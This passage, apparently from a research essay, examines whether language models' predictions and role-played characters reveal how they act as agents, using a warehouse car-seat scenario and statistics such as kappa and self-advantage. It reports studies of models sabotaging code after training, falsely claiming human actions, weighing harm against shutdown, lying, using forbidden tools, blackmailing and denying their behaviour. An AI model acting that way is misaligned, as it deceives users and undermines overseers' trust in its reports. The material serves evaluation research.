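She also needs to run each frame many times. A model that releases the car seats 40% of the time will hold them in most trials, so a single trial could make it look safe. Thirty-two runs would estimate that rate with a typical error of about nine percentage points. The prediction runs should preferably use several wordings, because she can't learn much about a mismatch from a prediction that flips when the question is rephrased. Ideally the model gets the same opportunity to reason in both frames. If it reasons for a page before predicting but has to act at once, the extra reasoning might explain a difference between its prediction and its action.

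In the agent frame, the experimenter should record an action. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks "Do you report it?", which gets a statement of intention, closer to a self-prediction. Choosing a lettered option while playing the manager is closer to acting, though the choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models had to carry out the tasks they chose. For the warehouse, the best record is probably a log from a working copy of the shipping system, where a program can detect a release without anyone interpreting the model's text.

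Finally, each situation needs a twin without the incentive. The experimenter replaces the Friday deadline with a harmless detail of similar length and runs both frames again. Suppose that with the deadline the model releases the car seats in 40% of runs, but predicts in only 15% that the manager would. Without the deadline, the figures are 20% and 10%. The part of the gap that appears with the deadline is

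(40 − 15) − (20 − 10) = 15 percentage points

The ten-point gap in the twin can't come from the deadline, so it must come from something else that differs between the frames, such as the second person or the presence of tools. Subtracting this gap assumes that the other influence is equally strong with and without the deadline. That is doubtful when rates are near 0% or 100% and have little room to move.

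An experimenter who finds no gap needs to know that her test could have detected one. She can check this with a positive control, a run in which she deliberately produces the effect she is looking for, such as by ordering the model to release everything. If the log shows no more releases than before, the model may not be following the prompt or the log may be missing its actions, and the absence of a gap means very little. A successful positive control shows that the test can detect some gaps, but whether it can detect a small one depends on the number of scenarios and runs.

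An experimenter who finds no link between a model's predictions and its actions needs the opposite control, a model known to predict itself well. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) made something close to this by saving one model at two points in training, when its reported preferences correlated with its choices at 0.25 and at 0.83. A measure that couldn't distinguish those two versions would be of little use on an unfamiliar model.

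### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose the experimenter tests 100 scenarios and the model declines to ship in 90 of them. In separate conversations it also predicts declining in 90, but the scenarios in which it predicts this have nothing to do with the ones in which it does it. Prediction and action will still agree, on average, in 82% of cases:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The model predicts declining and declines in 81 cases, and predicts shipping and ships in one. It therefore predicts only one of its ten shipments, which are what the warehouse owner is worried about. If it had always predicted declining, it would have been right 90% of the time without predicting any shipments. Agreement becomes even less informative as the worrying action gets rarer. If the model declines in 99% of cases and predicts declining in 99%, its predictions and actions would agree about 98% of the time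 even if they were unrelated.

In general, if the model declines at rate p and predicts declining at rate q, the agreement to expect by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this formula to compare the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks, and corrected for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

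When both rates are 90%, kappa is 0 at 82% agreement, 0.5 at 91% and 1 at complete agreement. The model that always predicts declining also gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa can't reach 1 when the rates differ. If the model declines in 90% of cases but predicts declining in only 70%, the answers can agree in at most 80% of cases. Chance agreement is 66%, so kappa is at most 0.41. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a general limit of (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) for two rates that differ by d, which is 0.62 here, but the limit for a particular pair of rates is often lower. A low kappa can therefore mean that the model's predicted rate of declining is wrong, that its predictions don't distinguish the cases it will decline from the others, or both.

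### Measuring the order and the level separately

Repeated runs make it possible to separate these errors. For each condition i, such as a quiet week or a Friday deadline, the experimenter has a measured release rate yᵢ and a predicted rate ŷᵢ. The correlation across conditions shows whether the predictions are higher where the measured rates are higher:

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)(yᵢ − mean y) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)² × Σ(yᵢ − mean y)²]

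Signed bias shows whether they are too high or too low overall:

bias = mean ŷ − mean y

Suppose the model releases the car seats in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of runs under four increasingly tight deadlines, and predicts 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%. The correlation is 1 but the bias is −17.5 percentage points, so the predictions rank the deadlines correctly by risk but greatly understate the risk. If the model had predicted 25% every time, the bias would be zero, but the predictions would be useless for choosing which deadlines to avoid. The correlation would then be undefined, and *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) counts it as zero.

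Even perfect predictions would not correlate perfectly with measured rates, because a limited number of runs gives only an estimate of each rate. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor could be expected to reach given this error. It equals the square root of the measurements' reliability, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between conditions:

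ceiling = √[real variance / (real variance + sampling variance)]

Suppose the true release rates lie around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across conditions. With 25 runs per condition, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so reliability is 0.5 and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.71. With 100 runs, the sampling error falls to 5 points and the ceiling rises to 0.89. An observed correlation of 0.4 would be about 56% of the ceiling with 25 runs and 45% with 100. If the model doesn't release the car seats under any deadline, there are no differences to predict and the correlation can't be computed.

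### Is the prediction about this model?

A model can predict its own behaviour fairly well by knowing how AI systems usually behave. In the generic-agent control, the experimenter tests for this by asking the model the same question, with the same information, about capable AI agents in general. If the model's answers about itself are more accurate than its generic answers, general knowledge of AI agents can't easily explain the difference. If they are equally accurate, the experimenter has no reason to think the model has special knowledge of itself.

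A related check is to compare the predictions with the behaviour of other models. Self-advantage is how well a model's predictions fit its own behaviour minus how well they fit other models' behaviour:

self-advantage = r(predictions, own behaviour) − average r(predictions, another model's behaviour)

If a model's predictions correlate at 0.60 with its own release rates and at an average of 0.58 with those of other models, its self-advantage is 0.02. Nearly all of its apparent self-knowledge would then apply equally well to the other models.

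Partial correlation asks whether the predictions add anything once the experimenter knows how models behave on average. Let r₁ be the correlation between the predictions and the model's own behaviour, r₂ the correlation between the predictions and the other models' average behaviour, and r₃ the correlation between the model's own behaviour and that average. Then

partial r = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

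If r₁ is 0.60, r₂ is 0.75 and r₃ is 0.80, the numerator is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0, so what models have in common accounts for all of the 0.60 correlation. A positive result would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction might reflect something general about the scenarios that the other models' average misses.

Before drawing strong conclusions from a failure on these tests, the experimenter should check how much model-specific variation there was to detect. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliably measured variation that is specific to a model as 1 − (r₃ / ceiling)². With r₃ at 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.89, that share is about 20%. The test is even harder when the models compared are nearly identical, such as those in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that differ only in the random numbers from which their training started.

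A prediction can fail all of these tests and still come from the model's own decision procedure. If many models decide similarly, a model that predicts by simulating its own decision will predict the others' decisions about as well as its own. Gordon's version of simulation theory also implies that the generic question should work as well as the personal one, because a simulator who knows nothing about an agent uses her own inclinations. Equal accuracy is therefore evidence against privileged self-knowledge but not against simulation.

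A better test for simulation is to calculate the self-advantage of the answers about the manager. If two models behave differently and each simulates a manager it has been told little about, its description of that manager should lean towards its own behaviour. If both had only learned the same facts about managers, their descriptions should be about the same. Even a positive result would leave some doubt, since post-training could have separately pushed a model's behaviour and its beliefs about managers in the same direction.

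### From matching choices to a shared procedure

Many rules give the same answer in any one case. When the failed inspection report is the newest message and a late delivery costs £1,000, all the rules below lead to holding back the car seats. The experimenter can tell the rules apart only by changing the situation.

| Situation | Hold after any failed report | Hold if the failed report is the newest message | Hold after a failed report if lateness costs under £5,000 |
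|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Newer messages arrive | Hold | Release | Hold |
| Lateness costs £20,000 | Hold | Hold | Release |

Suppose the model's predictions about the manager follow the first rule and its own actions follow the third. The two will match every time a late delivery is cheap, however often the experimenter repeats the test. Raising the cost separates them at once. A test of procedure therefore changes something that ought to matter and compares the predicted change with the actual one:

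predicted change = predicted rate after the edit − predicted rate before it

actual change = measured rate after the edit − measured rate before it

If the higher cost raises actual releases by 30 percentage points but doesn't change the predictions, the predictions don't account for something that influences the model's choice. A constant tendency to understate releases can't produce this result, because it would lower the predictions equally at both cost levels.

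The edits can alter payoffs, information or relationships. The experimenter might raise the penalty for lateness, mention that the inspector often makes mistakes, or make the supplier the manager's brother. The brother has to appear in both frames. Even then, a model that has learned that people are loyal to their families might predict that the manager will favour him, but refuse to favour him itself. That mismatch wouldn't rule out simulation, because the model can simulate a manager with loyalties it doesn't have.

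The test should include some edits that are expected to make no difference, such as changing the colour of the car seats. Otherwise, a model that predicts a change after every edit would seem accurate. The experimenter also needs a rule for what counts as a change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if it moved the rate by no more than 15.

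With enough edits, the experimenter can estimate how heavily each consideration weighs on the choice. A common method, logistic regression, fits an equation such as

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × cost of delay + b₂ × severity of the fault + b₃ × closeness to the supplier

where p is the probability of release and each b is a weight. She can fit it once to the model's actions and once to its predictions, compare the weights, and check both equations on situations she didn't use for fitting. Asking the model for its weights is a different test, because it measures whether the model can report its procedure. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, predicted about 80% of models' choices with such equations, but the consideration a model named as most important matched the equation's only 61% of the time.

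Similar weights would be much better evidence of a shared procedure than a few matching choices, because two unrelated processes would have to respond alike to many changes to produce them. They still wouldn't prove that the procedure is shared. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list that work differently but always produce the same result, so comparing their outputs could not tell them apart.

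To go further, the experimenter has to alter part of the network's internal activity and see whether the prediction and the action change together. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) did this for models' answers and their explanations of them. The prediction and the action could also change together just because the intervention stopped the model from reading the inspection report. The experimenter should therefore also ask the model a plain factual question about the report, and give most weight to interventions that change both the prediction and the action but leave the answer to that question the same.

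## When a model plays or predicts someone else, whose choices come out?

A model that holds back every faulty shipment in its own work can still write a thriller in which a warehouse manager hides a failed inspection and ships the car seats. Anyone who treats the manager's choice as evidence about the model needs to know how much of that choice comes from her character and how much the model would have produced for any character.

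### Simulators and their characters

One answer is that a pretrained network has no preferences of its own to reveal. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern rocks and people with opposite aims, and nobody would attribute one person's aims to the laws. The essay calls the network a simulator because it has learned a rule for extending texts, and it calls the characters and other things in those texts simulacra.

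Pretraining documents are full of people who want incompatible things and often fail to get them. To predict those documents well, the network has to be able to continue a text about any of these people, whatever their goals. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. The network will also predict a character's failure as readily as her success. Ambitious villains in novels tend to fail because of a careless oversight, so a likely continuation of a story about one will include the oversight. If the manager's scheme in the thriller collapses, that may reflect the conventions of thrillers rather than how well the model plans.

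*Simulators* also considers whether the network might be an agent that only wants to play roles. Such an agent should try to make its job easier, for example by steering stories towards more predictable text. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect this, because pretraining doesn't have the network write text and then reward it for the consequences. That seems right about pretraining, but post-training often rewards a model for what it has written. The argument that the network has no preferences is therefore weaker for today's assistants and agents than for GPT-3, the pretrained model janus mostly had in mind.

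Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a similar idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object but doesn't settle on one at the start. Several objects fit the answers it has given so far, so if the user gives up and then regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object. They think the conversation so far usually fits several characters in the same way, and that a single reply shows only one of them.

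None of this establishes that the network simulates anyone internally. The simulator view describes how a text develops token by token, and many internal processes could produce the same text. An actor playing a Victorian surgeon doesn't have to reproduce a surgeon's thinking. She reads about the period, notices which scenes will be difficult, and may use her own knowledge to solve a problem before working out how the surgeon could have solved it. A language model could imitate people in the same way, and it needs to more than an actor does, because it resembles people less than they resemble each other.

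Imitation of this kind might reveal more about the model's abilities than a faithful simulation would, because the model solves the problem itself. If the manager in a story finds a clever way to get the car seats inspected again by Friday, the model can evidently find one too. The story doesn't show whether the model would look for one when running the warehouse itself.

### The assistant as a character

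The assistant that people talk to may itself be one of the characters the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a network to model many personas and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what the finished system does. On this account, the same network writes both the manager in the story and the agent in the shipping system, and it can use the same internal representations for both.

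Marks and colleagues cite earlier work that found features inside the network for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, which activate strongly on text in which people show those traits. When researchers injected one of these features into the network's activity, the Assistant began to show the trait. So a feature that helps represent a secretive person can also make the Assistant secretive, which is close to the shared machinery that simulation theory requires. But it is unclear how far the Assistant's ordinary choices depend on such features, and a trait like secrecy is much less specific than a decision about car seats.

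Other evidence comes from training. Models that learn to slip insecure code into their answers also start to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that the training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would sabotage code. As this explanation predicts, the broader change doesn't occur when the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code and the same answers therefore no longer suggest malice.

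The Assistant also borrows from human characters in ways that make its predictions about itself false. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and claimed to be wearing a navy blue blazer. A human shopkeeper might say roughly this, but the system could do neither.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona fully explains a model's behavior. At one extreme, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. If the network did have hidden aims, the Assistant's plans could match the manager's perfectly and still be a poor guide to what the network would do, because it could abandon both characters once they stopped being useful.

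The 2026 essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* proposes that a model has no utility function behind its output and writes whatever makes the most coherent world, given its context. But when software carries out what the model writes, some of its predictions come true because it made them. The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". It defines a goal as a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is neither, because the sun will rise whatever the predictor does.

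If this is right, a tool call that holds the car seats is the model's prediction of what an agent like itself does next, and an off-line plan is the same prediction with nothing connected to carry it out. Plans would then be very good evidence of how the model would act, provided that it expected the same agent to be acting in both cases. That is a large assumption. In an experiment the essay cites, an AI had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down, and changing the identity that the prompt gave the AI affected its choice about as much as changing its goal. By the essay's account, the theory also doesn't yet cover goals that an agent at first thinks unlikely, such as winning an Olympic medal, and it lacks a full mathematical model.

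### A mixture of personas

A simple formula expresses the idea that a prompt affects choices by changing who the model is playing:

p(action | prompt) = Σ p(persona | prompt) × p(action | persona)

The sum runs over every persona the model might adopt. Suppose there are only two. The careful one holds faulty car seats 95% of the time and the hurried one 30% of the time. A prompt for a story about a manager late on a Friday gives the careful persona a probability of 60%, while a prompt that introduces the model as the warehouse's AI assistant gives it 90%. The probabilities of holding the car seats are

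story: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69

assistant: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

The network's weights and the two personas are the same in both cases. The gap of nearly 20 percentage points comes entirely from the change in how likely the model is to be playing each persona. An experimenter who saw only the two rates couldn't distinguish this from a single persona that behaves differently in stories.

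The model's own output changes the mixture as well. Suppose the manager in the story releases the car seats. The hurried persona contributes 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 to the probability of that choice, and the careful one contributes 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. After the release, there is a 0.28 / 0.31, or 90%, probability that the model is playing the hurried persona, and it will hold the next faulty consignment only 36% of the time. A long run of tool calls could drift away from a one-shot plan in the same way, even if neither persona changed.

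In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this formula to pretrained models. Their version makes what a speaker says depend on the context as well as on who the speaker is. This is more realistic, because a careful manager may hold back faulty car seats but release a box of dented pencils. Kang and colleagues also point out that a short description fits many people. A model that invents a loyal manager in one run and a disloyal one in the next hasn't contradicted itself, because the prompt allowed both. An experimenter who compares one story with one action may therefore be comparing two different people.

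Kang and colleagues say post-training narrows a model's range of personas because developers want one consistent voice whatever the prompt. Using real conversations, they compared seven pretrained models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. People's replies were about as predictable to the pretrained models as the models' own. For the tuned versions, people's replies were much less predictable than the models' own, which were very predictable, even when the models were instructed to simulate the user. If larger assistants are similar, the managers they play will tend to sound, and perhaps choose, like the assistant. Kang and colleagues doubt that a tuned model is still a simple mixture of human speakers.

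If choices depend this much on the prompt, a model may have no settled dispositions for a plan to reveal. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. On one theory they consider, a system has desires if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it promotes certain goals. That explanation fits badly when a slight rewording changes what the system does.

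Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies and leave the question open. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, whose desires are stable for as long as the conversation lasts. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce all the different outputs, some of which would then not reflect what the model believes. If every conversation has its own agent, an off-line plan from yesterday's conversation came from a different agent and is useful only so far as the two are alike. If a single agent is trying to please the user, the plan and the action have the same source, but the plan may be whatever the user hoped to read.

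### Taking the persona away

How much this matters depends on how often the persona makes a difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ANIMASK* with 40 stories that the models could not have been trained on. Half were English short stories from 2026 and half were unpublished Chinese drama scripts. The researchers stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each replayed it from there, acting all the main characters from detailed persona descriptions.

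In the replays, characters made 3,846 choices with consequences. For each one, Zhang and colleagues had the same model choose again without the persona, but with the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far. A judge model then rated both choices on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by means such as force, theft or deception. The judge also decided which steps would fit the persona, without seeing what the character had done.

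The main results cover the 2,824 choices made by characters whose interviews during the story showed that they still had the right traits and relationships. These choices fitted the persona 80% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. However, the choice made without the persona also fitted it about three-quarters of the time, so much of this apparent faithfulness didn't require the persona. The persona demonstrably moved the character to a different choice that fitted in 16% to 18% of cases for five of the models and in 7% for Gemini. When the choice made without the persona didn't fit, the character's choice did fit 54% to 68% of the time for the same five models and 36% of the time for Gemini.

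When the model played Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter who wants to restore her town's water supply, it investigated and confronted people where the model without the persona waited or approached cautiously. Another character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her confirmed this in every interview and received a perfect score for her traits. Yet when a situation called for force, it backed down, and so did the model without her persona.

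Isolde's case bears directly on the use of text as evidence, because the model described her values accurately and then chose as if she didn't have them. Across all the characters, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a character described its traits and how often its persona changed its choices (−0.22 to 0.09 across the six models). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the characters scored highly in the interviews, leaving little variation to correlate with their choices.

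Removing Sela's description also understates the persona's influence, because the model can still read several earlier scenes, written by a model that had the description, in which she behaves in character.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. The characters' choices fall on a five-step scale from yielding to crossing a line. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% when the persona called for pressing. Part of that difference arises because crossing a line is the top step, so any departure from it has to be milder. When a persona called for yielding, the character pushed harder a third of the time. Across all five steps, the published figures imply that characters went further than their personas called for in about 10% of choices and less far in about 7%.

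There is better evidence that the default itself is cautious. Without the persona, the model's choice was too mild for the character at about one point in six and too forceful at one in ten. The replays also tended to stall. Only seven of the 240 ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. In one original script, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses it. Zhang and colleagues used the same additional model to run the story world in every replay, though, so some of the shared tendency to stall could come from that model.

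Instead of a mixture, Zhang and colleagues describe each choice as a product:

p(action | persona, story) ∝ persona's call for the action × model's willingness to produce it

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we still have to divide the products by their total. Suppose the hurried manager's persona favours releasing the car seats by 0.70 to 0.30, while the model's willingness favours holding them by 0.80 to 0.20. The products are 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for holding and 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 for releasing. Their total is 0.38, so the model holds the car seats 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% of the time.

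In the mixture formula, a prompt that made it certain the manager was hurried would lower the figure to 30%, and the model's preferences would have no further effect. In the product formula, those preferences influence every character the model plays. The default's persistence in *ANIMASK* looks more like the product, but it doesn't rule out a mixture, because a model that represented hurried managers as fairly mild would make the same choices.

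### Predicting people in general

The characters in *ANIMASK* come with pages of description, whereas a question about what people do includes almost none. Gordon's version of simulation theory implies that the model should use its own inclinations in place of the missing description. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* provides a good test, with 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault. The crime has four levels of severity, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Each prompt ends with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?"

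On average, the six models, which included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting the culprit was right, and also when asked whether they would do it themselves. They answered yes only about half the time when asked whether people would do it. (Each answer was yes or no, so they expected reporting in about half of the scenarios, not from half of all people.) Their predictions about people depended much more than their other answers on how close the witness was to the culprit. When the culprit was a best friend burgling a house, o3-mini called reporting right but predicted that people wouldn't do it, out of loyalty.

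These models' answers about themselves matched what they called right rather than what they predicted other people would do. If they had predicted people by running their own decision procedure unadjusted, they would have given the same answer for people as for themselves. They must have used something else, either stored knowledge of how people treat their friends or a simulation with loyalty added.

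But "Do you report it?" is still a hypothetical question, and its wording makes the agreement with moral judgment less surprising. The culprit is the witness's friend or parent, but the question then switches to "you" without specifying that the culprit is close to the model. A model could reasonably answer as an outsider with no loyalty to the culprit, and for an outsider, what it would do and what is right are nearly the same question.

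The pattern also varies with post-training. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compares four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differ in size and in whether developers tuned them to follow instructions or to reason. The share of scenarios in which they expected people to report the crime ranged from 11% to 78%. One version judged reporting right 84% of the time but said it would report only 53% of the time, and it expected people to report 11% of the time. These figures don't show how accurate the predictions are, because the four people who annotated a sample of the scenarios judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it.

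### When a prediction carries the predictor's preferences

Gambles produced the opposite result. Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, 2025) asked models to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The standard rational rule is to pick the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People followed this rule only loosely, and their choices had a correlation of 0.48 with it. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's actual choices.

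When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to take the participant's place, its own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule. So its predictions about people closely resembled its own choices and were much less like people's actual choices. Under simulation theory, a predictor who fails to set her own preferences aside would make this kind of error.

A stored theory could produce the same error. People also tend to assume that others are rational, and when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer what someone wanted from their choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. The model may have learned this assumption from text, especially since, as Liu and colleagues suggest, editors remove many mistakes before publication. The step-by-step reasoning probably matters too, since without it GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the rule at only 0.28. Once a model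 has calculated both expected values, the better gamble is an obvious answer to almost any question about the choice.

GPT-4o could also depart from the rule. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions became less rational and closer to the human participants' actual choices. It could apparently simulate a less calculating chooser but didn't do so when predicting people.

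The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show whether current models make the same mistake. The somewhat newer models in the whistleblower study clearly predicted that people would fall short of the models' own standards, but reporting a friend is very different from choosing a gamble.

That difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. Stories about people who protect a friend or a parent are common, so the whistleblower prompts give a model an obvious reason to expect people to differ from it. A list of payoffs and probabilities gives no such reason, and the easiest way to answer is to solve the problem and assume that people would do the same. A prediction is therefore most likely to reflect the model's own preferences when the prompt says little about the person and the situation doesn't suggest a familiar human failing. A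 vivid character or a well-known human weakness makes the prediction less informative about the model, although *ANIMASK* suggests that some of the model's default behavior usually remains.

The question about the warehouse manager is not ideal by this standard, because managers who cut corners to meet a deadline are a familiar type and the answer may mostly reflect their reputation. A better question might be how she should divide one inspector's afternoon among four suspect consignments. Few texts describe what managers typically do about that, so the model would probably have to work out a division itself, and would be more likely to attribute to her the division it would choose.

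## Can models predict their own behaviour?

A warehouse owner who asks the model about its own behaviour doesn't have to allow for the manager's personality. The model's answer might also draw on information about its habits that no outsider has. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2024, and some of their results seem contradictory because the studies asked models to predict different things.

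### Predicting one answer at a time

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers. They first recorded a model's answer to an ordinary prompt, such as a request for the next country in the series Laos, Peru, Fiji. They then asked the same model what the third letter of its answer to that prompt would be. If the model had answered "Honduras", the correct prediction was "n". They also asked about more interesting properties, such as whether the model would have picked the wealth-seeking option.

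For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the first model's answers. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on Llama's answers, got 31.8% right. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, against 36.6% for a Llama trained on GPT-4o's answers. Training on more answers didn't close the gap, because the second model's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

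Binder and colleagues inferred that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, because a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did. Both had learned from the same records of that behaviour, so the records can't explain the advantage. A difference in general ability can't easily explain it either, since each model predicted itself better than the other model could. The researchers also changed how a self-predicting model answered ordinary prompts, without retraining its predictions. Its predictions then matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, whereas a model reciting memorised records would have kept predicting its old answers.

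Models' ability to predict their own behaviour failed for long answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models had no advantage in predicting themselves (74.5% accuracy against 76.5%).

A commenter in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a discussion of the work on the LessWrong forum, offered a simpler explanation. Perhaps training teaches the model to ignore the words "if you got asked this question", so it just works out the next country and gives the third letter. Language models can solve other two-step problems without writing down the middle step, such as naming the mother of the 42nd US president without mentioning Bill Clinton. On this view, a model predicts its own answers better than another model does only because it tends to give the same answer twice.

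The researchers replied that any two capable models can work out who the president's mother was, because their training text contains the facts, but they can't both work out which country Llama will name, even when one of them has trained on Llama's records. They also pointed out that models were poor at the task before training, when Llama 70B predicted GPT-3.5's answers better than GPT-3.5 did. But they accepted that the mechanism might be simple. *Looking Inward* suggests "self-simulation", in which the model computes its answer internally and then derives the property from it.

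The two sides disagree mostly about whether to call this introspection. The sceptical explanation is quite encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from off-line plans. If the model works out its answer and then describes it, the prediction comes from the same process as the answer, as simulation theory says it does in people. But this process covers only what the model can compute before it starts writing. The commenter proposed long answers as a better test, because a model that knew it disliked violent films could predict a negative review without composing it. The trained models failed on long answers, so a model may also fail to predict a morning's work in the shipping system, which amounts to a very long answer.

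In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue for a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its method is a more reliable source of information about its internal states than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and found that a model can seem to introspect without meeting this standard. Self-simulation may not meet it either, because an outsider can give Llama the original prompt and read the third letter of its answer, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama the hypothetical question.

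A later training experiment found no privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues showed models a record of something they had done and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed it. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Training improved the models' predictions, even for prompts from a new source, but a different model given the same training predicted their behaviour just as well. Self-simulation probably helps less with this task, since the model would have to work out its behaviour under two prompts and compare them.

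### Predicting rates across many situations

The warehouse owner would usually want to know a rate, such as how often the model releases failed goods when the deadline is tight and how often when it isn't. Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of this kind between June and August 2026, using nine evaluations. Four measured demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions, accuracy on knowledge questions, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, and choosing wrong exam answers that earn more points. The other five measured lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure, breaking an airline's rules for a customer, passing customers on to a human, and blackmail and similar acts in office scenarios.

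Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They counted each frontier model twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off, making twelve entries in total. They compared fifteen ways of predicting each entry's rates, and fixed their settings and main claims before scoring a set of held-out conditions. The table gives average correlations between predicted and measured rates for the most important comparisons.

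| What the models saw | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions considerably, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact questions, the difference between the personal and generic versions was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any advantage of the personal question is small. The 0.35 is weaker evidence against self-prediction than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the noise in each. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

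Models were no better than an outside analyst at predicting their behaviour from their own records. When a model saw its measured rates under some conditions and predicted the rest, its predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. The best of these predictors was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.53.

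The models behaved so similarly on the knowledge questions that there was almost nothing model-specific to predict. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, compared with about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. But the airline test is one of the weakest, because it has only seven conditions per model and the model was given only the opening of a long interaction. The demographic-bias test is more persuasive. It has 33 conditions, the model was given everything relevant, and most of the reliable variation was specific to the model. On this test, the personal and generic questions both scored 0.26.

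The correlation of 0.04 for plain self-report is partly due to models denying the behaviour outright. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback, Llama 3.3 70B said 0% for every subject, so its answers couldn't be used to rank the subjects. Blandfort and Pawar tried to get around such denials by changing the question. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. Asking models how many items on a list they would do, without having to say which ones, didn't help. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, produced informative answers about forbidden tools from only one model.

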